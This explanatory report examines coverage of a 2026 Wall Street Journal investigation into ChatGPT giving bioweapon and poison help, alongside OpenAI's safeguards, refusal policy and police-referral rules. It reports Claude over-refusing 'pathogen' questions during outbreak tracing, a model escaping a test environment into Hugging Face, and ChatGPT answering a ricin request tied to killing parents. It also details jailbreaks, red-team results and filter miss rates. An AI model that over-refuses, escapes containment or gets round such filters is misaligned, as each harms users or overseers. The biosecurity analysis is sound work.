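# How OpenAI and other AI developers answered the Wall Street Journal's July 2026 report on chatbots, biological weapons and poisons

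## What the Journal reported and how it knew

On 25 July 2026 the Wall Street Journal published an investigation into people who had asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, how to make biological weapons and poisons. The newspaper reported that hundreds of users around the world had done so after OpenAI upgraded the chatbot in the summer of 2025, and that some received detailed answers. OpenAI banned the users but did not tell the police, and no US federal law required it to.

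The Journal relied on people inside the AI companies, outside specialists and statements from OpenAI. Some of its findings are better supported than others, and judging them takes some knowledge of how developers try to stop chatbots from answering questions about biological weapons and poisons.

### Safeguards, jailbreaks and uplift

A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving dangerous help. Developers use several at once because each one misses things. During training, the developer rewards the model for declining certain requests, so it learns to refuse when someone asks for a nerve agent, for example. Because this refusal is learned rather than a fixed rule, the same question in other words can get a different result. A separate automated filter scores the user's message, the model's answer or both, and blocks the exchange when the score is too high. The developer also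 monitors whole conversations and accounts, often after the fact, using software to flag suspicious ones for human reviewers to read. Finally, the developer can ban the account, but the user keeps any answer the chatbot has already given.

If OpenAI banned someone who already had a detailed answer, then the training and the filter had failed and the monitoring had worked, though late. Stricter settings would stop more such answers but would also cause more over-refusal, which means refusing a legitimate request because it resembles a dangerous one. OpenAI's executives told staff that the models should not say "no" too often, so as not to block health researchers, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, a short summary of the Journal's findings.

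A jailbreak is a way of wording requests in the chat window that gets a model to answer what its developer trained it to refuse. *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술…“고교 지식만 있어도 따라 한다”* (이, 2026), an article in the Korean daily ETNews, reported that OpenAI's staff had not thought much of ChatGPT's ability in biology and chemistry when it first appeared in 2022. As its abilities grew, internal tests confirmed that users might get past the filters. Some users did, and OpenAI has since strengthened the relevant safeguards.

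Biological weapons and poisons generally differ in how widely they can cause harm and how much skill they take to make. A biological weapon usually spreads a virus or bacterium, which multiplies in its victims and may pass from person to person, while a poison harms only the people who take it in. The treaties on biological weapons also ban toxins, which are poisons produced by living things, such as the ricin one ChatGPT user asked about. Making a deadly virus takes years of hands-on expertise, according to sceptics cited in The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. That argument is weaker for poisons, some of which take far less skill to make. Alexe (2026), in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface*, written for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, treats "toxin-level attacks" as a risk in their own right.

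Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model's help than with other available sources. A correct answer gives little uplift if the person could have found the same information as easily in a library. OpenAI measured uplift in an early 2024 experiment, described in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course, then randomly divided each group between those who had only the internet and those who also had a model. Fortune (2025) reported that by June 2025 the company was warning of "novice uplift" from its coming models, meaning help that would let people with limited scientific knowledge create biological weapons. The Decoder noted that it remains an open question whether chatbots add a danger of their own or only make existing information easier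 to find.

### The findings and their basis

The clearest account of the Journal's sourcing is Pearl's (2026) *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, on the technology site Gizmodo. It quotes the newspaper as citing "current and former employees at the major AI labs, including OpenAI" and "policy advisers and researchers who study biological weapons". ETNews names one critic, Hamza Chaudhry, who leads national security policy at the Future of Life Institute, a group that studies large-scale risks from AI. Chaudhry's remarks, as 이 relayed them, were about what AI could do for attackers in general, such as helping a terrorist group learn from its failed experiments, and not about OpenAI's users.

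Pearl described "hundreds" of users who were "detected or otherwise known to be asking" about poisons and bioweapons, and remarked that the Journal did not fully explain what these detections were. The count leaves out anyone the monitoring missed, but it may still be too high because it can include novelists, bored teenagers and people testing the filter. OpenAI gave the figure some support by telling the Journal that most of the queries concerned poisons. It could hardly have said so without sorting the queries, so they seem to be real. The statement also helps the company, since a poisoning threatens fewer people than an epidemic. It does not show how many queries concerned something other than poisons, because a majority could be 55 per cent or 95 per cent.

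The link to the summer 2025 upgrade is uncertain. The Decoder focused its summary on GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August and whose biological risk rating the company reportedly lowered in the fall. But in July OpenAI had also launched ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and do multi-step research, as Teran explained in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation. 이 mentioned only an improvement in ChatGPT's functions. The timing also doesn't show that better models attracted the questions, because closer monitoring from that summer on would also have turned up more of them.

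The Decoder reported that some users got step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow, and 이 also attributed this judgement to people inside OpenAI. Their opinion deserves weight because they may well have read the exchanges, which almost nobody else has. But they formed it by reading, and The Decoder mentions no trial in which a novice tried to act on the instructions. Carrying out a laboratory procedure is much harder than understanding it on the page. The judgement matters mainly because it concerns novices, the group whose uplift OpenAI had said it feared.

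The most widely repeated phrase, "deadly accurate", passed through more people before it reached the public. Experts in biology and terrorism reviewed the exchanges at some later point and, in the Journal's words as Pearl quoted them, "judged some as deadly accurate, said people familiar with the matter". The quoted sentence names neither the experts nor the people who relayed their verdict. That verdict applies to some of the exchanges and concerns their accuracy. A passage from a good toxicology handbook would be judged just as accurate without giving anyone much more help than they could get from a library.

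The evidence is better for the bans and for the claim that OpenAI did not tell the police. OpenAI's reply, as Pearl describes it, did not deny either. The company told the Journal that it passes such queries to law enforcement when it considers them credible, real-world dangers, which implies that it did not see these queries that way.

Staff kept finding problematic answers after GPT-5's release, according to The Decoder. The Journal's sources also described a broader rise in questions about mass violence, to which chatbots sometimes offered plausible plans, according to the trade site CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). Neither outlet gave numbers for these claims, so readers cannot tell whether they reflect a trend or a handful of memorable cases.

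The largest gap is the number of users who got detailed answers. 이 wrote that not everyone who asked a dangerous question received an answer of the same quality, and that the exact number of cases is undisclosed. "Some" of several hundred could mean five people, in which case the safeguards would have stopped nearly everyone, or two hundred, in which case they would barely have worked. Pearl and The Decoder also give no figure for how many users needed a jailbreak and how many simply asked.

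The transcripts are not public either, for good reason, since publishing them would give everyone the instructions. But without them, independent toxicologists and virologists cannot check the experts' verdict or compare the answers with what a search engine returns.

Pearl read the Journal as strongly implying that these were real uses of ChatGPT rather than staged exercises. That reading reveals little about why people asked the questions. 이 wrote that it is unconfirmed whether the users were preparing a crime or testing how the system would respond, even for the one who spoke of harming family members.

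### Where retellings went further

Within days, news sites in several languages had retold the report, and a number of them dropped its qualifications. CybersecAsia opened its article by saying that hundreds of users had asked for instructions and that the chatbot had provided "detailed, workable answers", as if every user had received them. On the Russian news site Vesti, Захарова (2026) gave the same impression in *ChatGPT учил пользователей создавать биологическое оружие, пишет WSJ*, writing that people received a detailed guide in reply. More careful articles limited the claim to "some" users, as The Decoder did, or to "several cases", as Digi.no did in the Norwegian article *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026). Both wordings fit 이's account, and none of these articles gives a basis for saying that all the users got instructions.

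Retellings also strengthened the experts' verdict. Захарова said biologists had called ChatGPT's answers deadly accurate, dropping the word "some". *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures*, an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, describes the answers as "verified as accurate". An AI system generated that text, and the OECD states that the monitor's contents do not represent its official views. Still, a researcher who counts incidents from such a database would be treating an anonymous, second-hand judgement as a verified fact.

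Other retellings changed who said or did what. The Chinese service of the Russian state agency Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社), in *ChatGPT被曝提供生物武器制造指导，公司称“学生也能操作”* (2026), credited the remark about students to the company in its headline and to employees in its summary. The difference matters because an official admission by OpenAI would be much stronger evidence than the view of some of its staff. *ChatGPT довгий час давав рекомендації щодо створення зброї масового знищення* (2026), from the Ukrainian site InternetUA, made two errors. It said that the newspaper itself engaged the experts, which the sentence Pearl quoted does not support, and that OpenAI acknowledged the problem, whereas in Pearl's account the company defended its models as designed to refuse harmful requests.

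The Yeshiva World's *AI WARNING* (2026) was too mild in saying that OpenAI did "not always" report users to the police; The Decoder wrote that it reported no incidents at all. The same article describes researchers and users testing AI models to see what they would reveal. That sounds more like the New York Times article of April 2026, for which scientists shared their own conversations with chatbots. The Times had transcripts from known experts who were deliberately probing the systems, while the Journal had insiders' accounts of what strangers had typed.

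The accounts also differ in what they count. Pearl and The Decoder wrote of hundreds of users, while 이 wrote of hundreds of inquiries, and one user can send dozens. Digi.no wrote that people put the questions to "AI models such as ChatGPT", which extends a finding about one company's product to the whole industry.

Accounts also differ on when the queries began. Pearl dated them to the summer of 2025 and The Decoder to that summer onwards, but Захарова wrote that users started asking in February 2026. A likely explanation is that Захарова applied the date of one case to all of them. In the Korean daily Segye Ilbo, 김 (2026) retold the ricin case in *“부모 살해할 거야” 독극물 제조법 묻자 술술… AI의 섬뜩한 친절* and dated that single conversation to early 2026. The summer date has more support and is the only one that fits the Journal's link to the upgrade.

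The report also cited Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, as an example of over-refusal and of government control. According to Digi.no, Claude had refused questions containing the word "pathogen" when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was tracing an outbreak on a cruise ship. The Commerce Department had also temporarily restricted foreign use of two Anthropic models, according to Life.ru's *ChatGPT выдавал инструкции по созданию биологического оружия и опасного вируса* (2026). The report mentioned Google as well, whose chatbot Gemini has safeguards that are supposed to block such requests. CybersecAsia added that people had reportedly made similar attempts at other AI firms, which it did not name.

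## OpenAI's statement compared with its published safety records

OpenAI's answer to the Journal was short and general. According to Pearl, the company said it designs its models to refuse harmful requests and evaluates them for safety before release. It also said it can "identify and disrupt attempts to use its models to obtain harmful biological information", though Pearl took those words to be the newspaper's paraphrase of a spokesperson. All of this could be true even if every finding in the Journal's report is correct, because a company can train a model to refuse, test it and catch the people who get past its defences after the model has given some of them instructions.

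In the reply Pearl relayed, OpenAI did not dispute any particular finding. It implicitly accepted the queries, the bans and the decision not to tell the police, but did not say how many users got detailed answers or whether the experts were right about the answers' accuracy. Neither Pearl nor The Decoder mentions a response to the reported lowering of GPT-5's risk rating or to the executives' reported instruction about refusals. OpenAI may have told the Journal more than other outlets passed on.

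InternetUA's only source for its claim that OpenAI admitted the problem is another website, noworries.news, and it quotes nobody from the company. *ChatGPT и биооружие*, an article on a different Ukrainian site, kv.com.ua, covers the same reply but mentions no admission, only assurances that the models reject harmful requests and that each new version goes through a safety evaluation. InternetUA also reported that OpenAI promised to keep improving the safeguards, which someone may have read as an admission as the story was repeated.

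### What a High rating means

Readers can partly check these assurances against OpenAI's own documents, which follow its Preparedness Framework. The framework contains the company's rules for rating dangerous capabilities and deciding which safeguards a model needs. A model has High capability in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. The risk described in the framework, as Fortune explained in July 2025, is that attacks by people outside any government could then become more likely and more frequent.

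OpenAI can release a model with a High rating, but it must add safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal body, the Safety Advisory Group, judges whether they do. For GPT-5, the group relied on a confidential report about the safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document that accompanied the model, summarizes that report publicly. Outside groups test the models, but OpenAI sets the threshold, assigns the rating and decides whether its own safeguards are good enough. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, critics objected to a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, Fortune reported that month.

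In June 2025, Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* reported that OpenAI's executives expected their next models to reach the High level. In July, ChatGPT Agent became the first release that OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry. Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that "the risk is very real" and that models no longer only repeat what a search would find. But he added that OpenAI could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, in *Risky Business*, praised the company for choosing the High rating without definitive evidence.

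OpenAI rated GPT-5 High on the same precautionary grounds in August. It wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but that the model was "on the cusp" of being able to. It gave the rating mainly to prepare the organisation for later, stronger versions. SecureBio, a biosecurity group that tested the model before release, found it about as capable as o3, which OpenAI had released before it rated any model High.

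This makes the employees' remark about high-school students more important. If a beginner could have used an answer to produce a dangerous pathogen, OpenAI's staff would have seen something close to the evidence the company said it lacked. An answer about a poison would be much weaker evidence about GPT-5's biological rating. The Decoder does not report which kind of answer the employees meant.

### Refusals

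The claim that OpenAI designs its models to refuse is accurate for requests that clearly concern weapons but simplifies how they handle other biological questions. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced safe-completion, a training method that rewards the model for giving as much help as its safety rules permit instead of sorting every request into "answer" or "refuse". OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a question about the energy needed to light a firework display, which could come from a hobbyist or from someone building explosives. A model trained with the older method would answer or refuse based on the intent it inferred. Safe-completion lets the model explain the general principle and leave out the details that would make the answer dangerous.

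OpenAI applied this to biology by classifying requests by risk. It trained GPT-5's reasoning models to refuse all help with weaponisation and never to give detailed, actionable instructions for dual-use research, which can serve medicine as well as weapons. The models were still allowed to give general scientific explanations. An answer that a high-school student could follow step by step to make a pathogen would therefore have broken the company's rules, even if the user had a good reason for asking.

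OpenAI tested the training alone, excluding the filters. On difficult prompts written by testers with relevant doctorates, the main reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, gave an acceptable response 92.1 per cent of the time, compared with 82.9 per cent for o3. On a selection of risky requests resembling those of real users, the figures were 95.7 and 89.9 per cent. OpenAI chose both sets because they were hard, so the results do not show how often ordinary conversations go wrong. However, the conversations in the Journal's report were not ordinary, and gpt-5-thinking's failure rate of 4 to 8 per cent on hard cases is consistent with the answers the report described.

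The Decoder reports an instruction from OpenAI executives not to say "no" too often, but without names, a date or the exact wording. The stated aim of not blocking health researchers matches OpenAI's published policy. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5 system card that its biology rules erred on the side of caution and that it thought refusing harmless questions was the more likely mistake. Executives who believed this had a legitimate reason to ask for fewer refusals.

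The instruction would be more damaging if staff responded by loosening the rules on dangerous answers. The published scores are not enough to establish whether they did, because they date from GPT-5's launch and The Decoder does not say whether the instruction came before or after it. In the same card, OpenAI described another way to help researchers, a programme still in preparation that would give vetted life scientists a less restricted version of the model. This version would answer dual-use questions in detail but still block weaponisation. A vaccine laboratory could then get the answers it needed without any change to what anonymous users could get.

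### Tests before release

OpenAI did evaluate GPT-5 before release, and at some length. More than 400 outside testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours on it, although their work also covered subjects other than biology. Many were "red teamers", people whom a developer recruits to attack its system and report what they find. Their results were mixed enough that the card reads in places like a forecast of the Journal's findings:

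| Tester | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 19 biologists with doctorates | About 380 hours over 10 days | 46 reports of possible jailbreaks, 3 of them with practically useful weapons information |
| Gray Swan, a security company | 28,367 attempts by participants on its platform | 277 high-quality jailbreak reports |
| FAR.AI, a research organisation | 80 hours over a week | No jailbreak that got past every safeguard and still produced high-quality answers |
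| UK AI Security Institute | Tests with privileged access to the safeguards' design | Several jailbreaks of the model, one of which evaded every safeguard |

OpenAI added that its output filter would have blocked the three useful answers the biologists obtained. It reviewed 60 of Gray Swan's examples and concluded that the filter would have stopped 58 and that the other two were grading errors. OpenAI's case for releasing the model therefore depends heavily on the filter. The main exception is the British institute's successful jailbreak, which OpenAI was still patching when it published the card. OpenAI argued that anyone developing such an attack would have set off many warnings and eventually lost their account.

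The company also acknowledged that someone might discover a universal jailbreak, one that works across many different requests, after release. It considered this risk acceptable because it thought such jailbreaks would be hard to find and expected to respond quickly. *OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions* (Abdullahi, 2025) described a less formal test in October 2025, in which NBC News used a jailbreak to get dangerous help from four OpenAI models, including gpt-5-mini.

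The tests have a larger gap for poisons. Although the High rating covers both biology and chemistry, OpenAI concentrated its capability tests on biology because biological threats can be more severe, and used the results as a guide to the whole category. Its stricter rules for dual-use biology concern agents that reproduce themselves, which include viruses but not ricin. The first stage of its special filter looks for biology, so a question about an industrial chemical might never reach the second. According to OpenAI, most of the queries in the Journal's report concerned poisons, so the evidence in the card is strongest for a minority of them.

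General rules against helping with violence and other crimes still applied to poisons, and OpenAI also tested how well its models followed them. ChatGPT automatically sent each question either to gpt-5-thinking or to a faster model, gpt-5-main. When OpenAI combined known jailbreaks with requests about violence, gpt-5-thinking gave an unsafe answer about once in a thousand attempts and gpt-5-main about once in twenty. OpenAI gave the High rating to the reasoning model, and the card describes the special biological filter as covering the reasoning models' traffic but doesn't say that it covers gpt-5-main.

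None of the retellings addresses the possibility that some of the detailed answers came from the faster model, outside the protections that OpenAI described for High capability. The answers may equally have come from gpt-5-thinking, which would mean that those protections had failed. The Journal's sources could presumably tell from OpenAI's logs. Knowing which model produced them would make it much clearer what needed fixing.

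### Detection and bans

OpenAI's claim that it can "identify and disrupt" harmful attempts has the most direct support, because the company found and banned the users. Its documents add detail on how well its filter and account reviews work.

During a conversation with one of OpenAI's reasoning models, a small, fast program first checks whether the text is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model assigns the response to a risk category and determines whether the user may see it. In OpenAI's tests, the first program detected 96 per cent of biological conversations. The second detected about 84 per cent of the dangerous material in a deliberately difficult set, which included jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version. About a third of its alarms on that set were false. OpenAI accepted the false alarms in order to miss less dangerous material, so the filter favoured caution, regardless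 of what executives later told staff about refusals. The company reused these figures from ChatGPT Agent and did not retest the filter for GPT-5.

A rough calculation shows how good test results can coexist with hundreds of worrying conversations. Suppose the model gives an unacceptable answer to 8 per cent of the hardest requests and the two-stage filter misses about 20 per cent of those answers. If the failures were unrelated, about 1.5 per cent of such requests would get through, and someone who made 50 attempts would be slightly more likely than not to succeed at least once. The real chance could be higher, because wording that gets past the model may also get past the filter, or much lower, because OpenAI may ban the user long before the fiftieth attempt. Gray Swan's participants hit a block every four messages on average.

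OpenAI seems to have known that persistent questioning could weaken ChatGPT's safeguards. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* relayed that OpenAI's internal tests had shown by 2024 that prolonged questioning could draw increasingly dangerous biological guidance from the chatbot. In the GPT-5 card, however, OpenAI said there was a low risk of a user collecting dangerous information piece by piece. It cited a safeguard test in which novices could not gain significant uplift, but the card gives no further details.

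OpenAI uses experts in biological threats to review conversations afterward. It also tries to stop banned users from returning under other accounts, and in extreme cases it may notify the police. OpenAI argued in the card that even if a dangerous answer slipped through, this process would catch the misuse before it led to severe harm, because turning answers into a biological attack should take weeks or months. The bans the Journal reported fit that plan. Pearl mentions no attack by any of the users, but this is weak evidence that the safeguards work, because many of the users may never have intended one.

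The argument about time is much weaker for a poisoning. Someone who wants to poison a relative may need only one answer and a few days. A ban imposed after that answer would disrupt very little, leaving the company's referral rule as the main protection.

### Whether OpenAI lowered GPT-5's rating

The two outlets that discuss GPT-5's rating seem to contradict each other. The Decoder, citing the Journal, wrote that OpenAI flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 and downgraded it that fall. The Next Web did not mention a downgrade. It wrote that OpenAI rated both GPT-5 and its newer GPT-5.6 family High for biological and chemical risk and added safeguards.

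Both could be right about the summer, since The Next Web did not say how long GPT-5's rating lasted. They disagree about what happened next, and OpenAI's public record shows no reduction. The GPT-5 card still listed gpt-5-thinking as High after OpenAI added a section to it in April 2026. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' documents, found the wording on biological harm unchanged when OpenAI edited a related page in September 2026. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in late October, concerns users in mental distress, so it is unlikely to be the reported change, although its date fits.

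The Journal's sources may have meant an internal rating that OpenAI never published. One argument for lowering that rating was that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 met the threshold, and SecureBio had found the model no more capable overall than o3. The sources may instead have meant another model in the GPT-5 family, which includes several models with different ratings. OpenAI first treated one of its fast "Instant" models as High in biology in May 2026, according to its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). In a short summary, a decision to release a fast model with a lower rating could easily be described as OpenAI downgrading GPT-5.

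The Decoder names no model, gives no grounds for the decision and reports no denial from OpenAI. The published High rating for gpt-5-thinking probably stood throughout, though an internal downgrade remains possible but unconfirmed. The rating obliges OpenAI to keep the extra safeguards, so if the company had quietly dropped it, the safeguards would have become voluntary while the public card still presented them as a requirement.

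By the time of the Journal's report, the High rating covered more of OpenAI's models than it had a year before, so any move in autumn 2025 toward applying it less widely had not continued. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published in March, describes an approach to safety similar to that of earlier models in the series. GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast model, followed in May with its own High rating, and the GPT-5.6 family came after it.

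### Safeguard changes before the report

OpenAI had made most of the documented changes before 25 July 2026. In June 2025 it described protections for its upcoming models, including access controls and hardened infrastructure, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons*. Such measures protect a model from theft but don't limit what it tells users. OpenAI introduced the two-stage filter and the account bans with ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, and safe-completion with GPT-5 that August. It also gave developers who build products on GPT-5 a way to label individual users, so that it could block one dangerous person without cutting off a whole company.

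The next dated change came in April 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with what the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls its "strongest set of safeguards to date". OpenAI updated the card on 24 April to describe protections for developers' products. According to NeuronFeed, an AI news site, on the day of the release OpenAI began offering cash to outside researchers who could find weaknesses in the model's biological safeguards. ConductAtlas' *Document monitoring timeline* records another announcement about this "Bio Bug Bounty", dated 9 July. In May, OpenAI applied the High safeguards to a fast model, GPT-5.5 Instant, for the first time. This was arguably the most relevant change for ordinary users, given how much worse gpt-5-main had done against jailbreaks.

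In June, OpenAI published a biodefence plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), with five parts: giving trusted defenders access to AI, speeding up medical countermeasures, building earlier warning systems, strengthening diagnosis and response, and measuring risk and resilience. The first part continues the idea of separate access for vetted scientists. Most of the others would help society cope with a natural or deliberate outbreak, but would not change what ChatGPT tells an unvetted user. The plan defines biological threats broadly enough to include the misuse of "enabling information", but it would do little against an individual poisoning.

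이 reported that OpenAI's strengthened safeguards now block a role-play trick that had worked for some users. The repair has no exact date, but OpenAI probably made it before the Journal's report, since 이's article appeared three days later and describes the repair as already in place. 이 gives no test result for it. Blocking one trick also gives little assurance that the safeguards will block the next, so OpenAI's later tests on unfamiliar attacks are more informative.

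### Safeguard changes after the report

OpenAI has not announced any safeguard changes in response to the Journal's report. It made several changes within weeks of the report, but either gave other reasons for them or gave no reason.

In mid-August OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team and divided responsibility for biological risks, cyber threats and loss of control over AI among other units, according to Darth Sahara (2026), *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ*, on the Russian technology site iXBT. OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework and used it to rate GPT-6 Astra in September. Moving the work closer to the people who build the products could make it more effective, but it could also leave nobody whose main job is to insist on an inconvenient rating. That worry is natural after the reported dispute over GPT-5.

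OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, describes the change that best fits the problem in the Journal's report. The model can now apply stricter refusal rules, covering a wider range of dual-use subjects, to users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk. With earlier safeguards, OpenAI could block a particular answer or ban the account. Now it can also restrict a user who looks suspicious but has not done enough to justify a ban, without imposing the stricter rules on every health researcher. The value of this change depends on how accurately OpenAI identifies high-risk users, and the card's safety overview gives no figures for that.

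OpenAI also trained Astra to resist jailbreaks better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It tested Astra on a fixed set of attacks concerning biology, violence and cybersecurity, with the usual filters removed, and reported high refusal rates. Half of the attacks came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, so the results reflect more than memorised training examples. The comparison with older models is less useful because OpenAI had built the attacks to defeat those models, and it acknowledged that their low scores were to be expected.

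In a second test, automated attackers held long exchanges with Astra and adjusted their approach after each reply. Astra passed only if it withstood every attempt in a series. This imitates a determined user better than a list of single questions does. Astra again did better than earlier models, and OpenAI reported that it also refused fewer harmless requests. The latter result covers sensitive subjects in general, so it does not show whether Astra has become easier for virologists to work with.

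OpenAI linked some of its other precautions to a July incident in which one of its models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The company wrote that it tightened its controls on training and testing after that incident, and again when it realised that Astra might reach Critical, the framework's top level, for cyber capability. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's account of the preparations, also focuses mostly on cyber abuse. The Journal's findings may have influenced the new refusal boundary, but the card does not connect the two, and work on the boundary could have begun well before July.

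OpenAI published more documents in the autumn. Its *Deployment safety* page lists updates for other GPT-6 models and an addendum for GPT-Rosalind-6, a new version of its life-sciences model. None of the titles mentions the Journal's report or poisons.

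## Why banned users were not reported to the police

According to Pearl, OpenAI says it refers queries to law enforcement when it judges them to be credible, real-world dangers, but it reportedly referred none of the users it banned. CybersecAsia asked whether the company should have told the police anyway. The answer depends partly on the rule OpenAI's reviewers applied, which the company had published three months earlier, and partly on what the reviewers knew about the users, which it has not disclosed.

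### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a post dated 28 April, describes how the company handles conversations about violence. The process starts with software that scans what users write and how they behave for signs of harm or broken rules. An internal channel called AutoInvestigator also alerts staff to worrying activity, according to The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), another reprint of a New York Times article. OpenAI created it after discovering that a man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel on New Year's Day 2025 had used ChatGPT to plan the attack.

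Trained reviewers then examine the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, pass it on for closer study or ban the user. This step requires enough reviewers, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that had to search through millions of messages and could not keep up.

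If a user commits a bannable offence, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately. It may also close the person's other accounts, and users can appeal. In most cases, including most bans for violence, OpenAI takes no further action.

A small number of cases go on to a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the risk using "structured criteria" that OpenAI has not published. The company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The user does not need to have named a target, a method and a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

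Companies therefore ban users for breaking the rules, but refer them to the police, by passing on their identity or conversations, only if they seem likely to hurt someone soon. Someone who asks how to spread a pathogen through the air has broken the rules with the first message. But if that person never mentions a victim or a grievance, reviewers have little evidence of a coming attack. This could explain much of the gap between hundreds of bans and no referrals.

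A person with a gun can act within hours, but OpenAI itself expected a biological attack to take weeks or months to prepare. Someone starting those preparations could be very dangerous without being an "imminent" threat, and might have stopped using ChatGPT by the time they became one. OpenAI may interpret "imminent" loosely in these cases, but the April post mentions weapons development only as a prohibited use and does not explain how the test applies to slow preparations.

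### How the test changed

The rule has existed in some form since before 2026. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* described an earlier version that let reviewers report a user they considered an imminent threat to others. The rule's best-documented failure came in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in western Canada, where an 18-year-old killed eight people on 10 February 2026, six of them at a school.

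OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June without telling the police, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported. 凤凰网's *美媒披露2.8万条对话* (2026), a Chinese summary of a later Journal investigation, gives the fullest account of that decision. About a dozen employees discussed whether to report the account, and some investigators wanted to contact Canadian police because they thought the messages might point to real plans. Managers and lawyers decided against it, partly because they took the messages for fantasy and partly to protect the user's privacy. Two days after the ban, the attacker logged in through another existing account and continued similar conversations for months.

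*Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, on the website of the law firm Edelson, quotes OpenAI's test at the time for reporting users to the police. The test required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". Edelson is not a neutral observer. The April 2026 post keeps "imminent and credible" but drops "serious physical", which may be a change in the test or only shorter wording.

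On 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the company had not reported the account to the police because reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" in it. OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, so that it could treat a user as a risk even if they had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account to the police under the new criteria.

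Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* presented the letter as a promise to report threats sooner, made after Canadian politicians summoned the company's leaders. But O'Leary dated the work on the new criteria to "several months ago", which suggests it began before the shooting. The new measures in the letter were a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks on the automated systems' sensitivity.

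Of the users in the Journal's report, reviewers may have judged those banned in the summer of 2025 by the older, stricter test and those banned in 2026 by the more flexible one. OpenAI retroactively applied the new criteria to the Tumbler Ridge account. Pearl's description of OpenAI's reply to the Journal mentions no similar review of the people who had asked about poisons and biological weapons.

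Florida was also investigating OpenAI by April 2026 over a mass shooting at Florida State University. Pearl linked to NPR's coverage of that investigation as an example of chatbots allegedly giving attackers general advice and encouragement rather than a major new capability. OpenAI published its April post a week after NPR's story, but the post names neither Florida nor Tumbler Ridge, so only the timing connects it to these cases.

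OpenAI gave its first figure for law enforcement referrals on 30 October, three months after the Journal's report. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company made more than 200 between July and September, but gave no earlier total and did not break the figure down by country, type of threat or result. The figure therefore cannot show whether OpenAI became more willing to call the police after July, or whether any of the referrals concerned poisons or pathogens.

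The same announcement included new limits on violent conversations. Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on seriously harming someone, and that OpenAI may temporarily suspend the account if this happens repeatedly. OpenAI also promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo noted that the company had not committed to including referral counts by country or the number of bans, which are among the figures outsiders would need to judge the rule.

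### The ricin conversation

The best test of OpenAI's explanation is the case of the user who asked about ricin and spoke of killing their parents. Retellings disagree about the order of events. According to Digi.no, ChatGPT gave detailed instructions and the user then said they wanted to kill their parents. In 김's version, the user stated that purpose when asking, and ChatGPT answered anyway.

Kim's version would reflect much worse on ChatGPT's safeguards, because the model would have helped someone who had just announced a murder. Whether the threat came before or after the instructions matters less for the decision on whether to refer the user to the police, because a reviewer reading afterwards would have seen both.

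According to public accounts, the user named the intended victims and had instructions for a method. None of these accounts mentions a date or any step toward carrying out the plan. Under a strict reading of the older test, the missing date could have been enough to rule out a referral, but the newer criteria do not require a date. If 김 is right that the conversation took place in early 2026, OpenAI had probably already begun using the newer criteria.

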